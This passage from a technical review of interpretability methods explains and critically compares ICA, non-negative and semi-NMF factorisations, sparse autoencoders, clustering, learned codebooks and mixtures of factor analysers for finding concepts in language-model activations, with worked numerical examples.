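Excess kurtosis is 995 for a component that is on for one token in 1,000, 95 for one in 100, about 5 for one in 10, and close to zero for one in 5. By this measure, a detector for an uncommon word therefore stands out much more than a component for a subject present in a tenth of all text. Log-cosh reduces the difference, but it also responds to rare, large scores.

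To measure how much context a component needs, Liu and Han took the tokens on which it scored highly, removed the preceding text, and restored that text one token at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest and had its original sign. They averaged the required length over the examples, counting the token itself and stopping at 11 tokens. The rank correlation between this length and excess kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models, so components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context.

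The component for the word "after" in GPT-2, for example, has an excess kurtosis of 298 and depends only on the token itself. One exception is a component in Qwen that has a kurtosis of 184 but often depends on more than 11 tokens. Some of the correlation may come from layer depth, because early layers contain more components that depend on a single token.

ICA finds more than word detectors. Of the 150 sampled components, 54 responded mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases, while others tracked subjects, repetition or sentence structure. A financial component in layer 6 of GPT-2 stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The correlation compares ICA components only with each other. Measuring how much context SAE features need would show whether ICA favours single words more than other methods do.

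### Probing and targeted perturbation

Liu and Han tested whether the components are useful for a task, using two measures from SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. One of these, sparse probing, selects the few components whose average activation best separates one class of texts from the others, such as world news from other news, and trains a probe on only those components. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and better than both PCA and ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary of components with less compute. In layer 12 of Gemma, ICA also did better than SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries.

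ICA's advantage over PCA is good evidence that the choice of rotation matters. Both methods can return a full set of d components that contain the same information, but ICA concentrates more of the information about a class in a few of them.

Targeted probe perturbation trains a probe for each class, sets the N components most closely tied to one class to zero, and measures the effect on every probe. The intervention works well if it harms the probe for the chosen class and leaves the others mostly unchanged. ICA did better than the public SAEs when N was small or medium, but the SAEs caught up at larger N and sometimes did better.

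This may partly reflect the size of the components. ICA divides an activation among at most d components, whereas an SAE may divide a single concept among many narrower ones, so removing ten of each may change the activation by different amounts. When N is large, this difference puts ICA at a disadvantage, because it has only 1,536 positive and negative half-components in a full GPT-2 layer, and removing 500 takes out about a third of them. Comparing the methods when they change the activation by the same amount would separate the effect of selectivity from that of size.

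Liu and Han warn against relying on this measure alone, citing a 2026 audit by David Chanin that found it can be sensitive to benchmark settings. The measure also records the effect on probes, not on the text the model writes. ICA Lens lists practical steering as an open question under *Future projects*, including whether edits to the coefficients remain stable outside the benchmark.

### How far ICA and SAEs agree

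For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the most similar direction in a public SAE for the same layer. Most components had a moderate match, a few had a very close one and others had almost none. The component for "after" had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with its nearest SAE direction. The best match for a random vector among 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would be about 0.15, so 0.44 is far above chance. The nearest SAE feature was also the most active one on the component's top example. The two methods can therefore find directions that respond to the same word but differ considerably.

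A weak match could mean that ICA has found something the SAE missed, or that the component is mostly noise. Liu and Han list the sampled component with the weakest match in each model, and the similarities range from 0.08 to 0.10. The GPT-2 component is a well-supported detector for the word "water". The Gemma and Qwen components have low-confidence labels and an excess kurtosis of only 0.5 and 1.0, so they look more like noise.

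## What do non-negative and sparse factorisations find?

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) builds each activation from components that can add but never cancel each other. Sparse methods use only a few components from a large set for each activation. Both have produced many components that people can name, but what a component covers depends heavily on how many the analyst asks for.

### Why adding without cancelling gives parts

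Suppose that one neuron responds to any weekday, another only to Monday and a third only to Friday, and that the token "Monday" has activations (2, 1, 0) and "Friday" has (2, 0, 1). SVD without centring returns the components (0.94, 0.24, 0.24) and (0, 0.71, −0.71). To rebuild "Monday", SVD adds 2.12 units of the first component, which wrongly activates the Friday neuron, and 0.71 units of the second, which cancels that activation. NMF cannot cancel activations this way because its components and weights are all non-negative. With two components, it can rebuild both tokens exactly only by using (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), up to scale.

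If a neuron is zero for some token, an exact NMF can represent that token using only components that are zero at that neuron. A component can therefore include only neurons that are active whenever the component is present. This is why NMF components tend to look like parts of the data, such as the eyes or noses in a set of face images.

The classic algorithm starts from random positive matrices and alternates between two updates:

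C ← C ∘ (XDᵀ) / (CDDᵀ)

D ← D ∘ (CᵀX) / (CᵀCD)

Here ∘ and the division work entry by entry. The updates cannot produce a negative number, but an entry that reaches zero stays at zero. *Descent methods for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2008) notes that the algorithm can get stuck at a point where a small change would still reduce the error.

The Python library Ecco was an early tool for applying NMF to language models. According to the manual page Ecco's *NMF*, the library stacks the neurons of all layers into one table and reduces them to 10 components by default. The page's example reduces the more than 18,000 neurons of DistilGPT-2, a small model, to 32 components. Ecco then plots the amount of each component at every token of a text. It starts NMF from the same random seed each time, so repeated runs give the same components, though another seed might give different ones.

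Ecco sets negative activations to zero before factorising. This loses little information in GPT-2, whose activation function never goes below about −0.17. In models that use SwiGLU, negative activations can be as large as positive ones, so setting them to zero would delete much of the data.

### Semi-NMF

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, avoid this loss by requiring only the coefficients to be non-negative:

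minimise ‖X − CD‖² subject to C ≥ 0

The method extends k-means by letting a token belong to several groups to different degrees. A component's entries can be positive or negative, so it can raise the activations of some neurons and lower those of others.

The algorithm again alternates between two updates. With C fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best components:

D ← (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX

With D fixed, each coefficient is multiplied by a correction factor:

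C ← C ∘ √( [(XDᵀ)⁺ + C(DDᵀ)⁻] / [(XDᵀ)⁻ + C(DDᵀ)⁺] )

The superscripts denote a matrix's positive and negative entries, with the minus signs dropped from the negative ones. For example, the activation (2,−2) is twice the component (1,−1), so its coefficient should be 2. If the coefficient starts at 1, successive updates raise it to 1.41, 1.68 and 1.83, approaching 2. Ding and colleagues prove that neither update can increase the error. They start from a k-means solution and add 0.2 to every coefficient, because a coefficient of zero could never change.

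In a small example with seven data points and two components, the error was 0.27940 for SVD and 0.27944 for semi-NMF. Semi-NMF can match SVD whenever the points, projected onto the SVD's subspace, all lie on one side of some plane through the origin. A wide enough cone then encloses all of them, and its edges can serve as components. Uncentred hidden states often meet this condition because they share a large common direction. But many different cones work, so non-negative coefficients alone may be little help in identifying which components a model uses.

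### Groups of neurons in MLP blocks

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, apply semi-NMF with sparse components to the activations inside the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. At each training step, they keep the 1% of entries in each component with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. In Llama, this leaves about 143 of 14,336 neurons per component. They keep 5% for GPT-2, which has far fewer neurons.

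A component z is therefore a small group of neurons that tend to be active together. Multiplying it by the block's output matrix W₂ gives the vector that this group adds to the residual stream:

f = zW₂

Since this step is linear, the coefficients that rebuild the neuron activations also describe the block's output. They show which tokens contributed to each component. In Llama, for example, one component had its highest coefficients on forms of the word "resonate", and another on phrases about establishing or implementing something.

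The data came from 20 concepts, with ten sentences for each written by the language model GPT-4o-mini. The researchers extracted 100, 200, 300 or 400 components from several layers. To test a component, they had GPT-4o-mini describe it from its highest-scoring tokens, then write five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activation. The concept detection score is

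log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

More than 75% of the components scored above zero, but a component unrelated to its description would do so about half the time. The average scores are more informative. In Llama they ranged from 2.99 in the first layer (a ratio of about 20) to 0.48 in the last (about 1.6), with 0.81 in layer 12 (about 2.2). Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easier to decompose because its activations have passed through less attention and mix fewer concepts.

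Semi-NMF's scores were similar to or higher than those of public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and higher than those of SAEs with 100 components trained on the same 200 sentences. The second comparison gives semi-NMF an advantage, since SAEs normally learn from billions of tokens. The researchers trained 252 of these small SAEs and found it hard to avoid both components that were active too often and ones that were never active.

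### Steering with neuron groups

To test whether the components affect the output, the researchers added them to the model's activations while it continued the prompt "I think that". They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept, and the researchers kept the best setting for each component.

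Semi-NMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested and often matched or beat the difference in means, which the researchers computed from 72 sentences with the concept and 72 without. They argue that a difference in means also picks up unrelated concepts that happen to occur in the sentences with the concept, whereas semi-NMF separates them.

The absolute effects were small. In Llama, the combined score for concept and fluency averaged 0.45 out of 2 at the best layer listed and 0.10 at the first. The comparison with the difference in means was also somewhat uneven. In later layers, each component's description came from the words that its own output vector promotes most. The difference in means was then computed from sentences generated from that description, and judged on how well it reproduced a concept that the component's vector had defined.

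The test did not include PCA or ICA because earlier studies had found them weaker than SAEs. Liu and Han dispute that finding for ICA.

Steering the model's output worked better with the sparsest components. Scores were higher at all five layers tested when the researchers kept 1% of the neurons rather than 10%. The sparsest components were not clearly better for detecting concepts, as four of six layers scored higher with 10%.

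### How narrow concepts combine into broad ones

Shafran and colleagues also applied semi-NMF to its own components, reducing 400 to 200, then 100, then 50. For GPT-2 Small's representations of sentences about dates and times, components for single days merged into groups such as "weekend" and then into a general component for days of the week. Some merging is unavoidable when 400 components become 50, so the merging alone doesn't show that these groups reflect how the model works.

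The researchers tested this with 873 sentences about objects and their parts. They steered the models with each broad component and with the narrower ones below it, and compared which words became more likely. In Llama, the broad components promoted 46% of the words that their narrower ones promoted, compared with 5% for randomly chosen narrow components. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

They regard this as strong evidence that the hierarchy is not an artefact of the method. But the least-squares update makes each broad component a weighted combination of narrower ones, so their effects should overlap somewhat even if the grouping is meaningless. A stricter baseline would merge randomly chosen components and measure how well each merged component's effects cover those of the components it combines.

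The weekday components give more direct evidence. They shared a core set of neurons, and each had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores (logits) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. For example, amplifying Friday's neurons raised the logit of "Friday" by 1.3 and lowered those of the other days by 1.6 to 2.9.

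This arrangement fits well with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the days of the week are separate states in Llama. The shared core places the days near each other, and the exclusive neurons keep them apart. This does not require the days to form a ring, although Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the working days.

The experiments were small, so much of the method's usefulness remains untested. At about 20 tokens each, the 200 sentences give only about 4,000 activations, and the sentences come in groups of ten written to illustrate the same concept. Ordinary text has no such grouping and contains many rare concepts. More components usually improved concept detection, but at layer 12 of Gemma they made it worse. The experiments always used far fewer components than there were neurons, so they cannot show how semi-NMF would perform if a model has more concepts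 than dimensions.

### More concepts than dimensions

Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction almost at right angles to the others. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions exactly at right angles, but for many more that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, reading one concept picks up a little interference from every other concept that is present.

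In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If 20 other concepts are present with a strength of 1, their combined interference is typically √20 × 0.016, or about 0.07, small compared with a signal of 1. If 10,000 concepts are present, the interference is about 1.6, which is larger than the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur at once.

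To find such concepts, sparse dictionary methods usually minimise the following loss for an activation x with coefficients f:

‖x − fD‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error, and the second is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Counting the non-zero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but gradient descent cannot reduce that count because it stays the same when a non-zero coefficient changes slightly. The components' lengths must also be limited. Otherwise, doubling every component and halving every coefficient would lower the penalty without making the coefficients sparser.

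The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. If x is a unit-length component multiplied by a, the loss for a coefficient f is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a true coefficient of 3 becomes 2.5, and any coefficient below 0.5 becomes 0.

### A search for every token

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied this loss to BERT and required the coefficients to be non-negative. They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers so that they could follow a component through the model. They gave frequent words less weight when updating the dictionary, because these words would otherwise have dominated the result.

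One component responded to the word "left". In the input to the first layer, it did not distinguish "he left" from "the left hand", but by layer 4 it responded mainly to the verb. A classifier that used only this component's coefficient identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The comparison somewhat favours the component, because its classifier had to handle only one word and the researchers had picked the component for that word.

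Other components depended on more context. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples in layers 4 and 6 matched this pattern, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. Another, in layer 10, responded to repeated phrases regardless of their words.

Yun and colleagues also checked their labels by editing sentences. A component labelled "consecutive adjectives" scored 9.5 on a music review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. The score fell to 8.2 with negative adjectives and to 6.2 with neutral ones such as "electronic". The component therefore seems to respond partly to the language of praise, not only to a grammatical pattern.

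An iterative search found the coefficients for each activation. It usually converged within 300 steps, each requiring about two multiplications by the dictionary. This is practical for a small model but takes a great deal of computation for billions of tokens.

### One encoder pass

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single calculation:

f = ReLU(xW + b)

The matrix W and the thresholds b form the encoder, and the dictionary D is the decoder. Training adjusts all three to reduce the same loss over a large sample. Afterwards, one multiplication gives the coefficients of any new activation.

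The encoder is faster than a search, but it can't compare alternative explanations of an activation. For example, suppose a dictionary has the components (1,0), (0,1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and only one is active at a time. A search for the lowest loss selects the right one, though it shrinks the coefficient slightly. An encoder computes each coefficient separately from a weighted sum. Without a threshold, any weights that detect the diagonal component also give it a positive coefficient for at least one of the other two. A threshold can keep this coefficient at zero for the other two up to a strength of 1, but the encoder then also misses the diagonal component at strengths below 0.71.

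Barez and colleagues regard speed as the main advantage of SAEs over older dictionary methods, which sometimes produce better dictionaries. The main types of SAE differ in how they determine which coefficients are non-zero.

| Type | When a coefficient is non-zero | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with the λ penalty | Its weighted sum is above zero | Coefficients are too small |
| Gated | A separate gate is open | Reduces this shrinkage |
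| JumpReLU | Its weighted sum exceeds a learned threshold | Keeps the full value above the threshold |
| Top-k | It is among the k largest for that token | Every token has at most k active components |
| Batch Top-k | It is among the largest in a batch, k per token on average | Complex tokens can have more active components |

### Splitting and absorption

When analysts train a larger SAE on the same activations, one component often splits into several narrower ones. A component for "bank" may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is an improvement if the original mixed the two meanings. Splitting can also produce components that respond to particular words or phrases and are less useful than the general one. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting reflects how the model builds specific concepts from shared neurons. Even if they are right, dictionary size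 determines where the splitting stops, so an SAE can't be used to find a single correct number of components.

Absorption is a more serious problem for anyone who uses a component as a detector. Barez and colleagues give the example of a component for words that start with S, which may fail to respond to "short" because a separate component for "short" has absorbed part of its direction.

The loss favours this failure. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" along orthogonal unit vectors p and c, so the activation for "short" is p + c. An SAE can reconstruct it from two components with coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or from a single component in the direction of p + c with a coefficient of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is lower with the single component, which leaves the general "starts with S" component inactive.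 Top-k also favours the single component, because it frees one of the k places for another component.

A larger dictionary has more room for such special cases. The general component may then have a clear label and convincing top examples, yet miss many of the words it supposedly detects. Analysts can check for this by training a probe on the same concept and looking for tokens where the probe responds strongly but the component does not.

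### What each encoder assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each type of SAE has a built-in assumption about the geometry of concepts. Switching to another type can therefore reveal concepts that the first missed and hide some that it found. They focus on two properties of real concepts: some need more dimensions than others, and some cannot be separated from the rest by a flat boundary.

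Each component of a ReLU or JumpReLU sparse autoencoder (SAE) is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a model places morning, midday and evening at −1, 0 and 1 along a line, no single component can be active for midday alone. The SAE can still reconstruct all three activations accurately, so we could not tell from a low error that it has no component for midday.

Top-k selects components by comparing their weighted sums with each other. If the encoder has no thresholds, doubling the length of an activation doubles every weighted sum and leaves the same k components active, so two concepts that lie in the same direction at different strengths activate the same components. A fixed k also suits some tokens better than others. With k set to 32, an activation made of 5 concepts leaves 27 components for minor details, while for one made of 60, the encoder has to leave out or merge at least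 28 concepts.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE whose encoder uses distances to reference points. This encoder can select midday because it can respond to activations near a point and not to those on either side. The design also assumes that nearby activations express the same concept. In the earlier example of six points on two rays, this assumption led k-means to group points from different rays.

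### Where SAEs stand in 2026

SAEs remain the standard method for exploring a model's activations without choosing concepts in advance. Public SAE collections cover several Llama and Gemma models, including Gemma 3. JumpReLU SAEs have the lowest reported reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

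In a poorly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of the components may almost never be active, and several others may represent the same concept. The components also depend on the random seed, so Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat an SAE as one possible approximation of the activations, not as a list of the model's true concepts. If the concept is already known, they consider methods trained on labels more reliable.

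Semi-NMF has not replaced SAEs, mainly because nobody has compared them systematically at large scale. It is a practical option for a small set of texts on a known subject, where an SAE would have too little data. SAEs are better suited to broad samples with many rare concepts.

Some researchers now fine-tune the language model itself so that its activations are sparse combinations of the SAE's components, and in one version they also push those components towards right angles to each other. This makes the decomposition easier to identify while largely preserving the model's performance. However, the components then describe the fine-tuned model, and the original may represent the same concepts differently.

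## Do hidden states form clusters or local regions?

A factorisation rebuilds each activation from a sum of components, while a clustering algorithm sorts activations into groups, such as names of football players or amounts of money. People can usually say what the members of a group have in common, but this does not show that the groups are separate in the model, because clustering algorithms also divide data that has no gaps.

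### K-means and agglomerative clustering

K-means needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It works as follows:

1. Choose k starting centroids, for example k random activations.
2. Assign each activation to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of its activations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no activation changes cluster.

No step can increase the total squared distance between the activations and their centroids, so the algorithm always stops, but it may not stop at the best solution. Suppose the data are the points 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and the starting centroids are 0, 1 and 10. The last four points all join the third centroid, which moves to 15.5, and nothing changes after that. The squared error is 101, compared with 1.5 for the clusters {0, 1}, {10, 11} and {20, 21}. Analysts therefore try several sets of starting centroids and keep the solution with the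 lowest error.

Each round takes about n × k × d multiplications. For 500,000 activations, 400 clusters and 2,048 dimensions, that is about 400 billion, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

Agglomerative clustering, the usual form of hierarchical clustering, builds a tree. Every activation starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest clusters until only one remains. The analyst then cuts the tree at the desired number of clusters. Under Ward's rule, the closest clusters are the two whose merger adds least to the squared error. For clusters with a and b members and centroids μ_A and μ_B, the merger adds

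ab / (a + b) · ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

Merging two single activations at a distance of 2 adds 2 to the error. Merging two clusters of 100 activations each, with centroids equally far apart, adds 200. Ward's rule therefore tends to merge small clusters before large ones.

Unlike k-means, agglomerative clustering produces a tree that shows how narrow groups combine into broad ones. However, the algorithm never undoes a merger, and standard versions store the distance between every pair of activations. For 200,000 activations, that means storing about 20 billion distances, and doubling the number of activations roughly quadruples that total.

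Both algorithms usually measure Euclidean distance, so one outlier dimension can determine the clusters. If two activations differ by 1 in each of 768 dimensions, their squared distance is 768. If they differ by 30 in only one dimension, it is 900. Dividing every activation by its length makes Euclidean distance equivalent to cosine similarity, but an outlier dimension can still dominate the direction.

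### Why good scores don't prove that clusters exist

To choose k, analysts often plot the squared error against it and look for an "elbow", a point beyond which extra clusters help much less. Another common check is the silhouette score, which for each activation is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is an activation's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 indicates compact, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 indicates an activation on the border between two clusters.

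The silhouette can be high when there are no clusters. If points fill a line evenly, k-means with two clusters cuts the line in the middle, and the average silhouette is 0.63. It can also be low when the clusters are clear. For example, two Gaussian clusters in 768 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction and centroids 10 apart, hardly overlap. But two members of the same cluster are typically 39.2 apart and members of different clusters 40.4 apart, so the silhouette is only about 0.03.

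Analysts can also test stability by clustering two random samples and checking whether the same activations end up together. A round cloud fails this test because k-means can cut it in any direction. Points spread evenly along a line pass, even though they form no separate groups, because k-means cuts every sample near the middle. The high repeatability of k-means that Fel and colleagues measured in image classifiers is therefore not evidence of separate groups.

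### Groups of words in BERT

Latent-concept analysis treats every cluster of activations as a candidate concept. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied agglomerative clustering with Ward's rule to each layer of BERT. They started with about five million tokens of news text. To fit the distances into memory, they removed function words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. This left about 210,000 tokens, or 4% of the text. Clustering 200,000 tokens would still have required about 400 GB of memory.

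They tried the elbow and silhouette methods but found them unreliable. They chose 1,000 clusters per layer to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. The average cluster had 210 tokens, and since no word occurred more than ten times, a cluster of that size had to contain at least 21 different words. The filtering therefore favoured groups of related words over groups made of one repeated word.

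Three annotators examined 279 clusters of words from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87%) to be meaningful. They also examined 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters in the tree, and 142 of these formed a meaningful larger group. In one such pair, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages and the other contained decimal numbers used for sums of money.

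The clusters matched traditional grammar less well. Dalvi and colleagues counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same label. Only 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, though this rose to 50% when the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes. 23% of the clusters matched a pattern of capital letters, and a cluster could match both a pattern and a part of speech.

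Cluster labels can also be ambiguous. One cluster combined "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", which the researchers took as a sign of gender bias. But the words also all relate to home and care, so the cluster alone does not show which property they were grouped by.

The annotators did not judge a control group, such as the 210 activations nearest to a randomly chosen one. Even in a continuous space, neighbouring activations would tend to come from similar words, and people might find those groups just as meaningful. The 87% figure shows that nearby activations have something in common, but not that they form separate clusters. The labels also do not show whether BERT uses the groups to make predictions.

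ConceptX, a later tool from the same research group, gave annotators a graphical interface and suggested labels from existing linguistic categories.

### Clusters in models of program code

Code is a useful test case because software can label every token's grammatical role exactly. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, ran k-means with 350 clusters on about 310,000 tokens from each layer of CodeBERT and two other code models. They found no clear elbow either. They removed tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as "int" and semicolons, because these formed large, uninformative clusters.

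In the last layer of CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters matched a syntactic category at the 90% threshold, but these clusters covered only half of the categories.

The researchers then fine-tuned CodeBERT to predict the type of each node in a program's syntax tree, which raised the share of categories the clusters represented to 76%. Fine-tuning to detect compilation errors lowered it to 35%. The algorithm and the number of clusters were the same throughout, so these changes are good evidence that the clusters partly reflect what the model has learned.

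The researchers used student annotators and language models to label meanings that syntax trees do not contain. Early prompts without the surrounding code led to errors, such as labelling "<" an opening bracket where it marked a type. Later prompts included examples and clarifications. The researchers reduced 1,724 different labels to 43.

Sharma and colleagues connected the clusters with predictions by using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributed to an output. They then showed users the cluster that each influential token belonged to. In a study on recognising programming languages, these explanations scored 37 percentage points higher than highlighted tokens alone. Clusters can therefore help people interpret a token, but the model might make the same prediction without using the grouping.

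### Learned codebooks

Vector quantisation combines clustering with a small neural network. An encoder transforms the activation h into a vector z, the algorithm replaces z with the nearest vector e from a list called a codebook, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct h from e. Each codebook vector moves towards the running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. If the encoder and decoder left their inputs unchanged, this would essentially be k-means in small batches.

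Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, trained such a network on the last layer of four models, with 400 codebook vectors and the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25‖z − e‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The second term keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook. After training, the researchers represented each concept by the average encoder output in its group.

They compared the codebook with k-means and hierarchical clustering in 12 settings, which combined BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B with film reviews, toxic comments and news articles. For the Qwen model and film reviews, they also measured the cost:

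| Method | Tokens | Running time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 500,000 | About 9 minutes | 2.5 GB |
| K-means | 500,000 | About 7 minutes | 17.5 GB |
| Hierarchical clustering | 100,000 | About 3.5 hours | Not given |
| Hierarchical clustering | 200,000 | Not given | 229 GB |

Hierarchical clustering failed on larger samples. The codebook needed much less memory than k-means because it processed the data in small batches. K-means can also be run in small batches, so the difference may come from the implementation more than from the codebook.

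In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained a codebook to predict a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's, such as layer 12 from layer 8 in BERT. They wanted to merge information that the residual stream carries through several layers. Their decoder also receives the encoder's unquantised outputs, so some information can bypass the codebook. A low error is therefore weak evidence of how much information the codebook itself contains.

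Varying the size of the codebook did not reveal a natural number of concepts. For RoBERTa and film reviews, Garg and colleagues measured how many equally used vectors would give the same diversity of assignments. This number kept growing with the codebook, though more slowly at larger sizes: it was 30 for a codebook of 50, 139 for one of 400 and 185 for one of 1,200.

### Do the clusters affect predictions?

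To test whether a concept matters, Yu and colleagues removed its direction v from the activation that the model uses for its decision:

h ← h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v

They then measured how much the model's confidence changed. The codebook's concepts had the largest effect in 7 of the 12 settings, and k-means concepts had the largest in the other 5. In 9 settings, however, the best two methods differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The codebook's clearest advantage was for Llama on toxic comments, where confidence changed by 0.123, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for k-means.

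The results may be similar partly because a centroid contains the direction common to all activations. In the earlier example of a narrow cone, the centroid of any cluster has a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the common vector. Removing the centroid's direction therefore removes most of the common vector, whatever concept the cluster represents. Subtracting the overall mean from the centroid before removing its direction would give a more specific test.

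The test has another weakness when applied to the codebook. The codebook's concept vectors are averages of encoder outputs, but the researchers remove them from hidden states, which makes sense only if the encoder leaves directions nearly unchanged.

A comparison with SAEs also depended on how the researchers used the SAE. For Qwen3.5 2B and toxic comments, removing the codebook's concept changed the model's confidence by 0.30. When the researchers used the SAE to cluster tokens by their most active component, removing a cluster's average activation changed confidence by 0.09. Switching off the five most active SAE components directly changed it by 0.33.

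Garg and colleagues removed the concept assigned to a sentence's most influential token. They measured the effect on a separate probe trained to predict the label from the sentence's activation, so their results do not show how the language model would respond. Removing concepts found by the cross-layer codebook reduced the probe's accuracy most in 5 of 12 settings, compared with 3 for hierarchical clustering, 2 for a single-layer codebook and 1 for each of two types of SAE.

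The largest drop was for RoBERTa on film reviews, where accuracy fell from about 87% to 6%. An accuracy of 6% means that the intervention pushed most activations to the wrong side of the probe's boundary. Erasing the label information would instead have left accuracy near 50%, because there are only two labels to guess between. The single-layer codebook lowered accuracy to almost the same level, so the cross-layer design made little difference here.

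However, this study also had a stronger control, in which the researchers removed other codebook vectors that were in use but did not belong to the influential token. In 8 of 9 configurations, this hurt the probe's performance less than removing the assigned vector. All the codebook vectors probably contain the common direction, so that direction alone does not easily explain the difference.

The researchers also asked 14 people to guess RoBERTa-style sentiment predictions from word clouds of the assigned clusters, without seeing the original sentences.

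They matched the model's prediction 78% of the time with the codebook and 54% with hierarchical clustering, where guessing would give about 50%. The study used only 19 sentences, all from film reviews.

### Regions with their own directions

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) describes both a cluster's centroid and how its members differ, which a centroid alone can't capture. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applied this older statistical model to language models. All three researchers from the semi-NMF study also worked on this paper.

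The MFA divides the activations into K overlapping regions. For an activation x in region k, it assumes

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the region's centroid, the columns of Wₖ are R directions along which its members vary, z holds the amount of each direction, and ε is noise. Both z and ε have Gaussian distributions. The region therefore has the covariance matrix

Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

where the diagonal matrix Ψ contains the noise variance of each dimension. Training adjusts the centroids, directions, noise and region sizes to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

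Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an activation belongs to region k:

P(k | x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

Here πₖ is the share of activations in region k, and N is the Gaussian density. Unlike k-means, this rule takes a region's shape into account. Suppose region A is centred at (0,0), with a standard deviation of 5 horizontally and 1 vertically. An equally common region B is centred at (7,0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The point (4,0) is closer to the centre of B, so k-means would assign it to B. The mixture gives A a probability of 93%, because A spreads widely in the horizontal direction.

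An activation's probabilities across the regions always add up to one, even if the activation is unlike anything in the training sample. A region can therefore get a high probability by fitting better than the others, even if it fits poorly.

After choosing a region, the analyst can split the activation into the centroid μₖ and a local offset Wₖẑ, where ẑ is the estimate of z. As in any unconstrained factorisation, only the subspace spanned by the local directions is meaningful, not the individual directions.

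Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 mixtures to the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used two layers of each model and fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to each layer, using 100 million activations per fit. Each region has a centre and ten local directions, so the largest mixtures contain about 352,000 vectors.

Some regions were narrow and contained one word, such as "National", in different contexts. Others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. GPT-5-mini classified a sample of regions using the texts that fitted them best. Gemma's regions were more often narrow, especially when there were many of them, whereas Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. The researchers suggest that differences in normalisation and attention may contribute.

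Related regions were often close together. GPT-5-mini compared the themes of 670 regions, drawn from the mixtures with 8,000 regions, with those of their three nearest neighbours. In 61% of cases, at least one neighbour had the same theme, and in 20% all three did. The researchers conclude that several regions often cover one broader concept, such as emotions. They do not report the same comparison for randomly chosen regions, which would show how often GPT-5-mini finds a common theme by chance.

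### Are regions easier to interpret than SAE components?

Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of an average MFA decomposition is interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. They calculated this share by dividing the total length of the parts they judged interpretable by the total length of all parts. An MFA decomposition has two parts, the centroid and the local offset, while an SAE decomposition has one part for every active component.

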